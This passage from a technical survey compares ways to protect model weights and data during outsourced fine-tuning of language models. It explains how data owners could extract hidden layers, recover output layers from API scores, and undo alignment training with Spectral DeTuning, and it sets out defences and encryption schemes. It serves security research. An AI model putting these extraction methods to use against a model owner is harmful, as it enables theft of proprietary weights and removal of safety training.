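where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights and *H* describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The first term estimates the disturbance to the gradient, and the second rewards an increase in the loss. Suppose two ways of compressing a layer both disturb the gradient by 0.2, but one raises the loss by 0.5 and the other by 0.1. With λ at 1, their scores are −0.3 and 0.1, so GradOT chooses the one that does more damage to the emulator.

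GradOT uses this score to select which components of the attention matrices to keep and which channels of the feed-forward part to remove. It doesn't train the emulator, and for OPT-1.3B it keeps about 60% of the middle section's weights. The formula relies on an approximation for small changes, which is doubtful when GradOT removes about 40% of the weights, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

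The table compares the methods on OPT-1.3B by their average score over the eight tasks. The untuned full model scores 42.5, and ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 49.9.

| Emulator | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped layers | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 |
| Dropped layers with distillation | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
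| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |

ScaleOT and GradOT nearly match ordinary fine-tuning, so the data owner loses almost nothing by using them on this model. They also increase the difference between the emulator and the plug-in model, but the difference is still under five points, and every tuned emulator in the table beats the untuned full model. The plug-in model is better than the tuned emulator on average, but not on every task. With dropped layers and no distillation, the emulator scored slightly higher on WebQuestions, at 21.8% against 21.4%.

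The emulator's score before tuning, which Yao and colleagues also cite as evidence of privacy, indicates what a thief without suitable data would get. It is a poor measure of what the data owner has, because the data owner has data to train the adapter with. GradOT had the lowest untuned score, at 27.3, but training the adapter alone raised it to 45.0. On SciQ, the score rose from 49.4% to 88.2%.

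ScaleOT and GradOT both reveal more of the original weights than dropping layers does. In OPT-1.3B, about two-thirds of a layer's weights are in the feed-forward part. ScaleOT gives the data owner four complete adapter layers and the unchanged feed-forward part of about 14 emulator layers. GradOT gives the data owner the adapter and 70% of the feed-forward channels, also unchanged, in all 20 middle layers. Each method therefore reveals about 56% of the weights in the transformer layers, compared with 50% for dropping alone. The simplified attention matrices, which are not counted in the 56%, reveal still more. ScaleOT also gives the data owner exact copies of the layers it ranks as most important.

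### Raising the emulator's loss by a fixed amount

According to Zhong and colleagues, emulators made with existing methods often remain capable enough to be misused. Their method, LLEOT, keeps a fixed margin between the emulator's loss and the full model's. If *w* stands for the adapter's weights, the aim is

*L*_emulator(*w*) = *L*_full(*w*) + *c*

for the same constant *c* whatever the adapter's weights are. A constant has no effect on a gradient, so the adapter would receive the same gradients as it would from the full model and learn the same things. The emulator's predictions, however, would stay worse by the same margin throughout the training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a margin of 2 would multiply it by about 7.4. If the full model's perplexity fell from 30 to 13 during tuning, the emulator's would fall from about 222 to 96.

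LLEOT addresses the main weakness of the earlier methods, which is that tuning repairs much of the damage that compression did. Zhong and colleagues report that LLEOT adapts models well, limits misuse of the emulator, and protects the model's parameters and capabilities.

A higher loss doesn't always make a model less useful, though. Suppose the full model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3. A margin of 2 could reduce these to 0.08 and 0.04 and spread the rest thinly over thousands of irrelevant words. The loss would be much higher, but "yes" would still be the most likely answer. Accuracy on real tasks is therefore a better test of capability privacy than perplexity. The equation also covers only changes to the adapter, so the margin doesn't limit a data owner that trains the emulator's own layers. The defence then depends on how hard it is to undo the damage by training those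 layers.

### Handing over half the model to get better results

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives data owners more to train. Several data owners share a model, and each receives a smaller model, the proxy, and trains all of its layers with LoRA. The server combines the results and puts the trained layers back in the full model.

To choose the layers for the proxy, the model owner measures how much each one changes the vectors that pass through it:

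influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. A layer with an average similarity of 0.99 has an influence of 0.01. The model owner keeps the layers with the least influence to itself, so it would leave this layer out before one with an influence of 0.2. The proxy is an exact copy of part of the original model. In the main tests, it contained about half of the model, or 3.5 billion of LLaMA2-7B's 7 billion weights.

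The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four question-answering tasks and over four sentence-classification tasks from a benchmark called GLUE.

| Model | LLaMA2-7B, questions | LLaMA2-7B, GLUE | Mistral-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 46.0 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| Proxy, untuned | 22.4 | 52.1 | 25.1 | 44.2 |
| Proxy, tuned | 42.6 | 86.0 | 47.1 | 85.6 |
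| Full model with the tuned layers | 59.4 | 80.4 | 66.9 | 84.5 |

On the question-answering tasks, the data owner's proxy does much worse than the model owner's full model with the tuned layers inserted (the plug-in model), perhaps because the layers missing from the proxy hold some of the necessary knowledge. On GLUE, the proxy does better than the plug-in model, by 5.6 points for LLaMA2, so the plug-in model fails the condition that it should beat what the data owner already has. A data owner that only needs to classify text would do best to keep the proxy.

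Fan and colleagues conclude from the untuned proxy's low scores that compression reduces the risk to the model owner. As with GradOT, the tuned scores do not support this conclusion. Fan and colleagues do make clear that by protection they mean less direct exposure of the proprietary model, not a formal guarantee.

Tests by Fan and colleagues also cast doubt on how well ordinary offsite-tuning works with larger models. Xiao and colleagues had compared plug-in performance with ordinary fine-tuning only on language models with fewer than 2 billion weights. When Fan and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B with half of the model removed, ordinary offsite-tuning scored 47.0% on questions and 55.4% on GLUE, hardly better than no tuning, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.9% and 88.6%. The shortfall was smaller on Mistral. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have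 found the best settings for offsite-tuning, but they suggest that the results for OPT-1.3B may not hold for larger models.

FedProxy closes most of this gap by giving the data owners more of the model. When they received 70% of LLaMA2-7B, the full model with the tuned layers averaged 74.7% over all eight tasks, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The average was 69.9% when they received 50% of the model and 56.7% when they received 30%.

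### Recovering the missing layers

Xiao and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not fully shown that offsite-tuning leaks no information about the model. They left it to future research to test whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and adapter. It is not clear that anyone has done so. The main experiments on ScaleOT, GradOT and FedProxy measure how well the models perform, and don't include an attempt to recover the hidden weights.

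*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered the complete final layer of a commercial model by sending it queries. A data owner in offsite-tuning or split fine-tuning doesn't need this attack, because the model owner gives it that layer. The attack also doesn't reveal the middle of the model, because it recovers only the final layer.

The data owner can't work out the exact weights of the missing layers from the layers it has, because many different layers could fit in the same gap, such as the one between layers 5 and 8 of OPT-1.3B. But to get a working model, it only needs replacements that do a similar job. These are easier to find when the layers are dropped at regular intervals. In the OPT-1.3B example, the missing layers are 4, 6–7, 9–10, 12, 14–15, 17–18 and 20–21, so the data owner has the real layers on both sides of every gap, and no gap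 is longer than two layers.

ScaleOT offers a possible way to fill such gaps. Its harmonisers learn by predicting the next word of public text, so training them doesn't require the outputs of the layers they replace. For models with about 7 billion weights, the number of weights trained was only 1% to 2% of the model's total. With harmonisers, the tuned emulator for OPT-6.7B averaged 49.5 on the eight tasks, compared with 35.6 for the one with dropped layers. The ScaleOT emulator also keeps more layers, and its layers were chosen more carefully, so the difference isn't all due to the harmonisers. Still, a data owner that received an emulator with gaps could train its own harmonisers on public text and might recover much of the lost performance.

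If the data owner could also query the full model, it could train its replacements for the hidden layers to reproduce the full model's answers. When the emulator is distilled, the model owner has already done part of this work by training the emulator to imitate those layers.

A convincing test of an emulator would give the attacker the adapter, the emulator, public text and a realistic amount of computing power to repair the model. Testers would then measure how well the repaired model performs on many tasks, including ones unrelated to the data owner's text, and compare it with a public model given the same extra training. To assess parameter privacy, they would also count the weights that the data owner received unchanged. A model owner can count these before sending anything.

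How much an emulator reveals also depends on the size of the model. Xiao and colleagues found that an emulator with about a third of the middle layers was good enough, but noted that this would still be huge for a model like GPT-3. A third of 175 billion weights is almost 60 billion, which few model owners would consider a small disclosure.

### Tracing a leaked copy

A model owner that can't keep its weights secret may still be able to find out who leaked them by using a watermark, a hidden feature that identifies a model. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed one in *EmbTracker* for federated learning, in which every client receives the full model and any of them could leak it.

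The watermark makes a model respond to a secret word in an unusual way, such as by adding a particular link to its answer. The server creates it as follows:

1. It picks a word and trains only that word's embedding until the model gives the unusual response whenever the word appears. For LLaMA2-7B, this changes 4,096 of the 7 billion numbers.
2. It assigns each client a different secret word, calculated from the client's digital signature.
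3. Before sending the model to a client, it copies the trained embedding to that client's word and restores the original embedding of the first word.
4. If it later finds a suspicious model, it sends prompts containing each client's word. The client whose word triggers the response is the source of the leak.

The server needs to train the embedding only once, however many clients there are. The watermark survives the clients' own training because methods like LoRA don't change the embeddings. The server can check a suspicious model by sending it prompts, as any customer could, without access to its weights.

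In tests with ten clients, the right word triggered the response at least 95% of the time, while other clients' words did so less than 10% of the time. For most text tasks, the watermark changed accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points. It generally survived further fine-tuning and the removal of up to 30% of the weights. When a client added a second watermark by the same method, the original still worked 98% of the time, but the new one worked too, so both parties could claim to own the model. Zhao and colleagues propose registering each watermark with a trusted authority, so that the earliest one counts.

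They assume that clients don't know about the watermark and don't work together. Two clients that compared their copies from the same round would find that only two words' embeddings differed. Each client has the original embedding of the other's secret word, so they could exchange these and remove both watermarks. This is a serious weakness in a project with only a few participants.

Even with a single data owner, a watermark could help show that a leaked copy came from that data owner and not from the model owner's own staff. In offsite-tuning, the model owner could mark the embeddings it sends in the same way. The mark would disappear if the data owner passed on only the inner layers, or if someone combined them with other embeddings. It also would not help against a data owner that keeps the emulator without sharing it, because the model owner could not query that copy. A watermark can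 make it easier to prove who broke a contract, but it cannot recover leaked weights.

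## What the data owner learns by querying the hidden part of the model

A data owner in split fine-tuning receives no emulator, but it can learn about the body from the vectors that the body returns.

### Why every training step is a query

In each training step, the data owner sends the activations *a*₁ to the body and receives *a*₂, then sends the gradient *v* = ∂*L*/∂*a*₂ and receives *u* = ∂*L*/∂*a*₁. Both *a*₂ and *u* depend on the hidden weights. With LLaMA2-7B, each contains 4,096 numbers per token position.

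An honest-but-curious data owner only has to store the replies it receives during the training it is already paying for, and the model owner can't detect that it is storing them. A malicious data owner can choose *a*₁ and *v* freely, because the model owner doesn't know whether they came from a real text and a real loss.

### Reading a single layer from its gradients

Suppose the body were one linear layer, *y* = *Wx*. The returned gradient would then be *u* = *W*ᵀ*v*. Take a matrix *W* with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), which the data owner doesn't know:

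- It sends *v* = (1, 0) and gets back (2, 1), the first row.
- It sends *v* = (0, 1) and gets back (0, 3), the second row.

Two queries reveal the whole matrix, whatever the input *x* was. A layer with only one output takes a single query, because its gradient is its list of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take 4,096 queries. Each token position counts as one query, so a few long texts would be enough.

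The method stalls when there are more layers. With two linear layers, the gradient reveals only the product *W*₂*W*₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Real networks also put a nonlinear function between the layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the gradient becomes

*u* = *W*₁ᵀ*DW*₂ᵀ*v*

where *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. *D* changes with the input, so each query gives information about only one pattern of neurons.

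An attacker can look for inputs at which a single neuron switches on or off. If a neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − 2*x*₂) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, the neuron adds (3, −6) to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. When the gradient jumps by (3, −6), the attacker can't tell whether this neuron has turned on or one with the opposite weights has turned off. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) explains that gradients alone therefore reveal the weights of a two-layer network only up to their signs. The attacker needs the network's outputs to determine the signs.

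Researchers have since extracted deeper ReLU networks, but according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, none of their methods scale to commercial language models. Such models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes to the input that these methods require. They also use other nonlinear functions, contain attention and normalisation layers, are far larger, and return outputs with limited precision. Split fine-tuning removes the first obstacle, because the data owner sends vectors and receives gradients directly. It may also reduce the problem of limited precision, but the other obstacles remain.

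### Training a substitute for the hidden layers

A data owner can get a useful model without recovering the exact weights. Li and colleagues tested whether participants in split federated learning could train a substitute for the server's layers. In this setup, several clients hold the first layers of a model and send activations and labels to a server, which runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns only gradients. The attacking client knows its own layers exactly and the architecture of the server's layers.

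Li and colleagues designed five attacks, which use three approaches:

- **Making examples.** The attacker starts with random noise, picks a class, and uses the returned gradients to adjust the noise until the loss for that class is low. It then trains the substitute on many such inputs. A variant trains a generator network to produce them.
- **Matching gradients.** The attacker sends images from a similar public dataset, each with several different labels, and trains the substitute *S* to return the same gradients as the server's layers *V*. If *C* stands for the client's layers, it minimises ‖∇ₓ*L*(*S*(*C*(*x*)), *y*) − ∇ₓ*L*(*V*(*C*(*x*)), *y*)‖².
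- **Training on real examples.** The attacker has some of the original training data and uses it to train new layers behind its own real ones. The basic version ignores the gradients. A variant compares the gradients for right and wrong labels to estimate which classes resemble each other.

The target was VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. Li and colleagues had trained it to 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of copies made with up to 100,000 gradient queries. Random guessing would score 10%.

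| Attack | Data the attacker has | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted noise | None | 91.6 | 83.5 | 35.5 |
| Generator network | None | 91.9 | 84.9 | 18.8 |
| Gradient matching | Similar public images | 92.0 | 80.3 | 12.5 |
| Real examples | 1,000 training images | 92.1 | 90.8 | 70.3 |
| Real examples with gradients | 1,000 training images | 92.0 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

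Li and colleagues highlight an accuracy of over 90% with five hidden layers. That result comes from the two attacks that had real training images, and the more accurate one made no queries. It worked because the attacker held the other six layers. A complete model that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on the same 1,000 images was only 49.6% accurate. The attacks without training images reached 80% to 85% with five hidden layers and at most 35% with eight.

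In joint fine-tuning, the data owner has all the data for its task, so its obvious attack is to train a model on real examples. But that model might be good only at that task, and much of a language model's value lies in its other abilities.

The number of hidden layers an attack can copy varies. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the original model was 68.6% accurate. Gradient matching produced a copy with 68.4% accuracy when there were three hidden layers, 57.9% with four and 1.3% with five. On a different network, MobileNetV2, the copy reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10 with five hidden blocks of layers, compared with 93.8% for the original. Gradient matching also depends on knowing the architecture. In a test with 10,000 queries, its accuracy fell from 66% to between 11% and 18% when the substitute was slightly longer, shorter, wider or thinner than the hidden part. The accuracy of most other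 attacks changed little.

### Why fine-tuning helps the attacker

Gradient queries are most useful when all the replies come from the same function. If the server is training its layers from scratch, their weights change so much that the same query gets a very different reply in each pass through the data. In fine-tuning, the hidden weights are frozen or change slowly, so replies from the beginning and end of the job are still consistent with each other.

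With five hidden layers, Li and colleagues' two attacks that generate their own examples scored 83% and 85% against a fine-tuned model, but 36% and 40% against one trained from scratch. Gradient matching scored 80% against the fine-tuned model and 12% against the other. Fine-tuning may not explain all of the difference, because the attacks on the model trained from scratch began only at pass 160 of 200, and other clients were training that model at the same time.

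LoRA should make the replies even more consistent, since it leaves the original weight matrices unchanged. Fine-tuning thus helps both the data owner's attack and the model owner's, because in each case the other party's weights barely change.

In the tests on models trained from scratch, sending false examples lowered the final model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. A data owner that did this would damage a model it was paying for, so it would do better to record its normal traffic or wait until training was over. The model remains split after training, so the data owner can keep querying the body, although it no longer receives gradients.

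### Whether this works on language models

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a data owner copies the body of a real language model during split fine-tuning. The April 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists seven kinds of attack on split fine-tuning, but not this one. In the model stealing it describes, the server copies the client's layers, as in the UnSplit attack by Erdoğan and colleagues.

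*LLM-Attack Suite*, which Politis and Pappas released in October 2026, includes a module for copying the body by sending queries to the hidden layers and training a student network on the outputs. They tested it only on a small artificial network, where the trained student matched the original more closely than an untrained student did. This shows that the code works, but provides little evidence about the risk to a language model.

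*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) describes a defence that limits extracted copies to about 1% accuracy, roughly the same as guessing. That rate suggests a classification task with about 100 classes, so the result doesn't settle the question for text generation either.

The closest experiment on a language model, in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different threat. Many strangers train a model together, each holding a few layers, and a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every layer. To prevent this, the system regularly picks a random invertible matrix *T* for each boundary between participants and builds *T* into the weights on one side and *T*⁻¹ into those on the other. The two cancel out, so the model works as before, but layers collected at different times are incompatible.

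Long and colleagues assembled a copy of Llama 3.2 1B from such mismatched layers. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level.

Rebuilding a language model from incomplete information may take too much computation to be worthwhile when the attacker cannot compare its copy with the working model, as in this test. Long and colleagues also describe an attacker that can. If the same text produces the vectors *X* at one time and *X*′ at another, then *X*′ = *XT*, and the attacker can solve for *T* with ordinary linear algebra. The theft then takes almost no computation compared with training. They consider this impractical in their system because an attacker would struggle to get the same text processed at both times.

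A data owner in split fine-tuning can send the same text as often as it likes and sees the body's inputs and outputs, so the 60% figure is not a lower bound for its attack. But the attack is harder in one respect, because the data owner has to replace many nonlinear layers instead of finding one matrix.

Li and colleagues' failed attacks with eight hidden layers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their clients never saw the model's outputs. When clients could query the predictions, older extraction methods produced very accurate copies even with many hidden layers, as long as the attacker had similar images and enough queries. In split fine-tuning, the data owner receives the body's complete output vectors, which contain more information than predictions do.

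The 28 hidden middle layers of LLaMA2-7B have about 5.7 billion weights. The reply to each token contains 8,192 numbers, so the replies to about 700,000 tokens contain as many numbers as there are hidden weights. An ordinary fine-tuning job with 3,500 training examples of 200 tokens each reaches that total. Some of the numbers will be redundant, and having enough equations doesn't mean that anyone can solve them, but the hidden weights are probably not protected by a lack of information.

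The main obstacle is more likely the training needed to use the replies. The data owner could train a substitute *S* to minimise the average of ‖*S*(*a*₁) − *a*₂‖², which is how a model owner distils an emulator. Xiao and colleagues used much more text for this than a typical data owner has. The data owner could add public text if the model owner let it send enough. Known methods seem unable to produce an exact copy of the body. A smaller substitute that works well on the data owner's kind of text seems feasible, but someone would have to test it.

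### Recovering the output layer from a model's scores

A data owner that uploads its text to a fine-tuning service holds none of the model's layers and sees only what the service returns. If the service returns detailed scores, these can reveal the model's last layer, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed in 2024. This attack reveals nothing new in split fine-tuning with a tail or in offsite-tuning, because the data owner already has the last layer.

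The last layer multiplies a vector of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has numbers (32,000 versus 4,096 in LLaMA-7B), so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (2, 1) gives the scores (2, 1, 3), and the vector (0, 4) gives (0, 4, 4). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so all possible answers lie in a plane. An attacker who collects enough answers will notice this and conclude that *h* is 2.

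For a real model, the attacker sends *n* random prompts and puts the scores into a matrix *Q* = *WH*, where *W* is the last layer and *H* contains the hidden vectors. The rank of *Q*, which is the number of independent directions in it, grows with each new prompt until it reaches *h*, then stops. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, the attack estimated *h* as 2,047. The attacker can also use *Q* to calculate *WG*, which is the last layer multiplied by an unknown *h* by *h* matrix *G*. As with other networks, the answers alone can't reveal the exact weights.

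Commercial services did not return every score, but in early 2024 OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The attack raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fixed fifth token. Subtracting the known increase gave the four tokens' original scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt.

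The researchers had OpenAI's permission to attack five models. Finding the vector length cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and extracting their complete last layers cost $4 and $12. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the length cost $200. The researchers estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000, but they did not do it. OpenAI confirmed that all the lengths were right.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA2-7B, it has 131 million weights, or about 2% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers before the last one are nonlinear.

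OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have prevented it, because an attacker who can raise a token's score can search for the increase that makes that token the model's most likely output. This takes about 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Most commercial services no longer let customers adjust the scores.

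### Recovering the original weights from several fine-tuned versions

A model owner may also want to keep a model's original weights secret while giving customers fine-tuned versions of it. For instance, the original might lack the safety training of the released versions. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show that someone with several versions fine-tuned using LoRA can often calculate the original weights with a method called Spectral DeTuning.

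A model owner usually merges a LoRA update into the weights before releasing a model, so the customer sees only the sum. For version *i*, that sum is

*W*′ᵢ = *W* + *M*ᵢ

where *W* is the original matrix, the same for every version, and *M*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ is an update of low rank. One version alone doesn't reveal how to separate the two parts.

Suppose each update changes only one row of the matrix, a change of rank 1. Version A changes row 1, version B changes row 5, and version C changes row 9. With only A and B, an attacker would see that rows 1 and 5 differ but wouldn't know which version had the original of each. With all three, each row is the same in at least two versions, and that shared row is the original. Real LoRA updates change every number in the matrix, so the attacker can't simply compare rows, but the updates still affect only a few directions.

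Spectral DeTuning looks for the *W* and *M*ᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖*W*′ᵢ − (*W* + *M*ᵢ)‖², with the rank of each *M*ᵢ at most *r*

It starts with the average of all the versions as its estimate of *W*, then repeats two steps:

1. It subtracts the estimate from each version and keeps only the *r* strongest components of the difference. These become the new *M*ᵢ.
2. It subtracts each *M*ᵢ from its version and averages the results to get a better estimate of *W*.

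The attacker doesn't need any text or have to run the model. It can also work out the ranks, because *W*′ᵢ − *W*′ⱼ = *M*ᵢ − *M*ⱼ, and the rank of this difference is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on the language model Mistral-7B, the image generator Stable Diffusion and an image classifier. They prepared 15 LoRA versions of each, and five were enough to recover the classifier's behaviour almost perfectly. For Mistral-7B, the calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and effectively undid the model's alignment training.

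The attacker must have the merged weights of the layers it wants to restore, so the method can't restore the body in split fine-tuning or the layers left out of an emulator. It applies when the model owner sends complete models. A vendor might sell a hospital one version for referral letters, another for billing and a third for research summaries, each with its LoRA update already merged. Several customers with one version each could also pool them. In federated learning, every client receives a new version each round, but these versions share much of their training, and the method can't distinguish changes common to all of them from the original weights.

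In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family released in several LoRA-aligned versions, so they were warning about future releases. A model owner can avoid the problem by releasing only one merged version of each original model. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA should also stop this method, since the updates would no longer be low-rank.

### Training a copy on the model's answers

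Any data owner that can use the finished model can also train a student model on its answers. The student learns by ordinary fine-tuning, with the model's answers in place of human ones (*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, 2026). According to *SODA* (2026), this is the standard way to copy proprietary models, because their services return only text. The goal is similar behaviour rather than an exact reproduction (*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, 2026).

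Each query teaches the student more if the service returns probabilities along with the text. If the model's next word is "fever", the text alone gives the student one right answer. If the service also reports probabilities of 0.6 for "fever", 0.3 for "infection" and almost zero for "Tuesday", the student also learns how good the alternatives are.

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of copying with output-layer recovery. They first reconstructed the last layer from the top scores in fewer than 10,000 queries, then trained small student models to replace the rest. A data owner who holds the head and tail could skip the first stage and start with real layers at both ends.

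Hiding the weights, however securely, does not prevent this copying. *SLIP* (2024), which presents a protocol for dividing a model's weights between two computers, explicitly warns of this. It claims only that, under its assumptions, an attacker has no other method.

### Limiting what queries reveal

Most defences against copying were designed for services that return text or scores. They work less well in split fine-tuning because the data owner itself runs the tail, which produces the scores and text.

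| Defence | What it does against an ordinary customer or client | What changes in split fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of queries | Gives the attacker less to train on | Training requires many queries, and so does using the finished model |
| Withhold scores | Blocks output-layer recovery and leaves only text to copy from | The data owner calculates every score on its own machine |
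| Alter the scores or rewrite the answers | Makes the student learn less from each reply | The model owner never handles the scores or the answers |
| Look for suspicious queries | May catch an attacker who sends unusual prompts | A data owner that only records its normal training traffic does nothing unusual |

Limiting the data owner to a small number of queries did not stop most of Li and colleagues' attacks when fewer than four layers were hidden. With five hidden layers, cutting the number of gradient queries from 100,000 to 10,000 lowered the accuracy of the copies from 83% to 77% for adjusted noise, from 85% to 81% for the generator network, and from 80% to 66% for gradient matching.

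*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the service still return scores, but first multiply them by a matrix trained to remove what they reveal beyond the predicted token. *Trace Rewriting* applies a similar idea to text by changing the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In split fine-tuning, the model owner could make such changes only to the body's output vectors. This would disturb the data owner's training, because the tail needs those vectors to make good predictions.

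Li and colleagues tried to make the client's layers less useful to a thief. They added a penalty to the training loss that keeps the weights in those layers small, so that the layers extract fewer features from the images. The table shows the results with five hidden layers and an attacker who trains on 1,000 real images.

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy of the original (%) | Accuracy of the copy (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
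|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 90.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.00005 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.0002 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 8.6 |

The penalty harms the copy about twice as much as the original. Even at the strongest setting, though, the attacker still has a usable classifier, and the original loses almost seven points. The penalty would be harder to apply to a language model, whose head and tail come from expensive earlier training. Shrinking their weights could damage abilities that the data owner has too little text to restore.

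## Encryption, secret sharing and secure hardware

Noise and training penalties blur the numbers that one owner sends to the other, which usually lowers accuracy. Homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and secure hardware are meant to hide the numbers completely during computation, as the ideal trusted third party would. But most fine-tuning systems that use these methods are slow or protect only one owner's secrets.

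### How homomorphic encryption works

With ordinary encryption, a computer has to decrypt data before calculating with it. Homomorphic encryption lets the computer add and multiply numbers that stay encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read the result.

A toy version of a common scheme keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Suppose the data owner's secret key is 7, and it wants to encrypt the activations 2 and 1. For each, it picks a random number *a* and a small error *e*, calculates *b* = 7*a* + *e* + 100 × activation, and sends the pair (*a*, *b*):

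- For the activation 2, with *a* = 123 and *e* = 3, *b* is 1,064, which leaves 64. The data owner sends (123, 64).
- For the activation 1, with *a* = 456 and *e* = −2, *b* is 3,290, which leaves 290. The data owner sends (456, 290).

The model owner has the weights 3 and 2 and needs to compute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1. It multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 2, adds the results, and returns (281, 772). The data owner calculates 772 − 7 × 281 = −1,195, which wraps around to 805. It then divides by 100 and rounds to get 8, the right answer.

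The errors make the key hard to find. Without them, anyone who knew one of the activations could work out the key from its pair. But the errors grow with every operation (here to 5), and if they grow too large, the result is wrong. Real schemes use much longer keys and reduce the errors with procedures that take a lot of computation.

These schemes can only add and multiply, so programs have to approximate other functions, such as the softmax in attention. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is also much slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a matrix multiplication took 1.26 seconds when both matrices were encrypted and 0.28 seconds when only one was.

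### Fine-tuning on encrypted text

Rho and colleagues leave all the training to the model owner. The data owner encrypts the embeddings of its text and sends them to the model owner, which trains a LoRA update on them. The model owner can't read this update because the data owner has the key, but it later uses the update to answer encrypted prompts with encrypted results.

The model owner therefore sees only how much data arrives and when, and it can't use the tuned model for anyone else. The data owner sees the embedding layer, which it needs to prepare its text, and the finished model's output. It has to trust the encryption and trust the model owner to follow the protocol, since the scheme assumes an honest-but-curious server. The other weights stay with the model owner, but Rho and colleagues say their method does not prevent anyone from stealing a model by querying it.

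They tested a BERT-style model with only two layers. LoRA and a simpler attention function cut a training step on one GPU from 424 seconds to 61. On eight GPUs, one pass through the training data took from 7 hours for a small dataset to 202 hours for a large one. The average score on six language tasks was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, by involving the data owner in every layer. The server multiplies the encrypted activations by the model's weight matrices. The data owner decrypts each result, adds the contribution of its own LoRA update, applies the nonlinear functions, and encrypts the new activations for the next matrix.

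One training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or 216 seconds per token. At that speed, a single pass through 3,500 examples of 200 tokens each would take almost five years. The work is easy to divide, so 1,000 such machines might finish in two days. The traffic is modest. For the 16 tokens, a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns needs about 370 kilobytes. (Frery and colleagues give 267, but this counts only half of each returned ciphertext.)

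Encryption requires whole numbers, so Frery and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. This barely affected the model's quality. After 2,500 training steps on maths problems, perplexity was 1.2391 with rounding and 1.2381 without. However, they ran this test without encryption, and compared encrypted with unencrypted training for only five steps.

The method protects the text and the LoRA update, but Frery and colleagues assume that the base weights are public. It would not protect secret weights, because the data owner knows the activations *x* it sends and gets back *Wx* for every matrix *W*. It can calculate *W* from about one token for each of the matrix's inputs, as it can when it recovers a single layer from its gradients. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, 128 training steps of 16 tokens would be enough.

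### Encrypting only the updates

Encryption takes much less computation when it covers only the updates that clients return in federated learning. In *FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025), each client fine-tunes a full copy of LLaMA2, with 7 or 13 billion weights, on its own machine. The client sets the smallest entries in its LoRA update to zero (20% of all entries at first, later 50%) and encrypts the result. The server adds up the encrypted updates. Encryption takes about 15 seconds per client, and decrypting the total takes less than a second.

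FedShield-LLM does not encrypt the model's weights, so every client can read them. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) also protects only updates and saves more time by encrypting just the most important LoRA parameters. In its tests, encrypting these parameters removed information about the update much faster than encrypting the same number at random.

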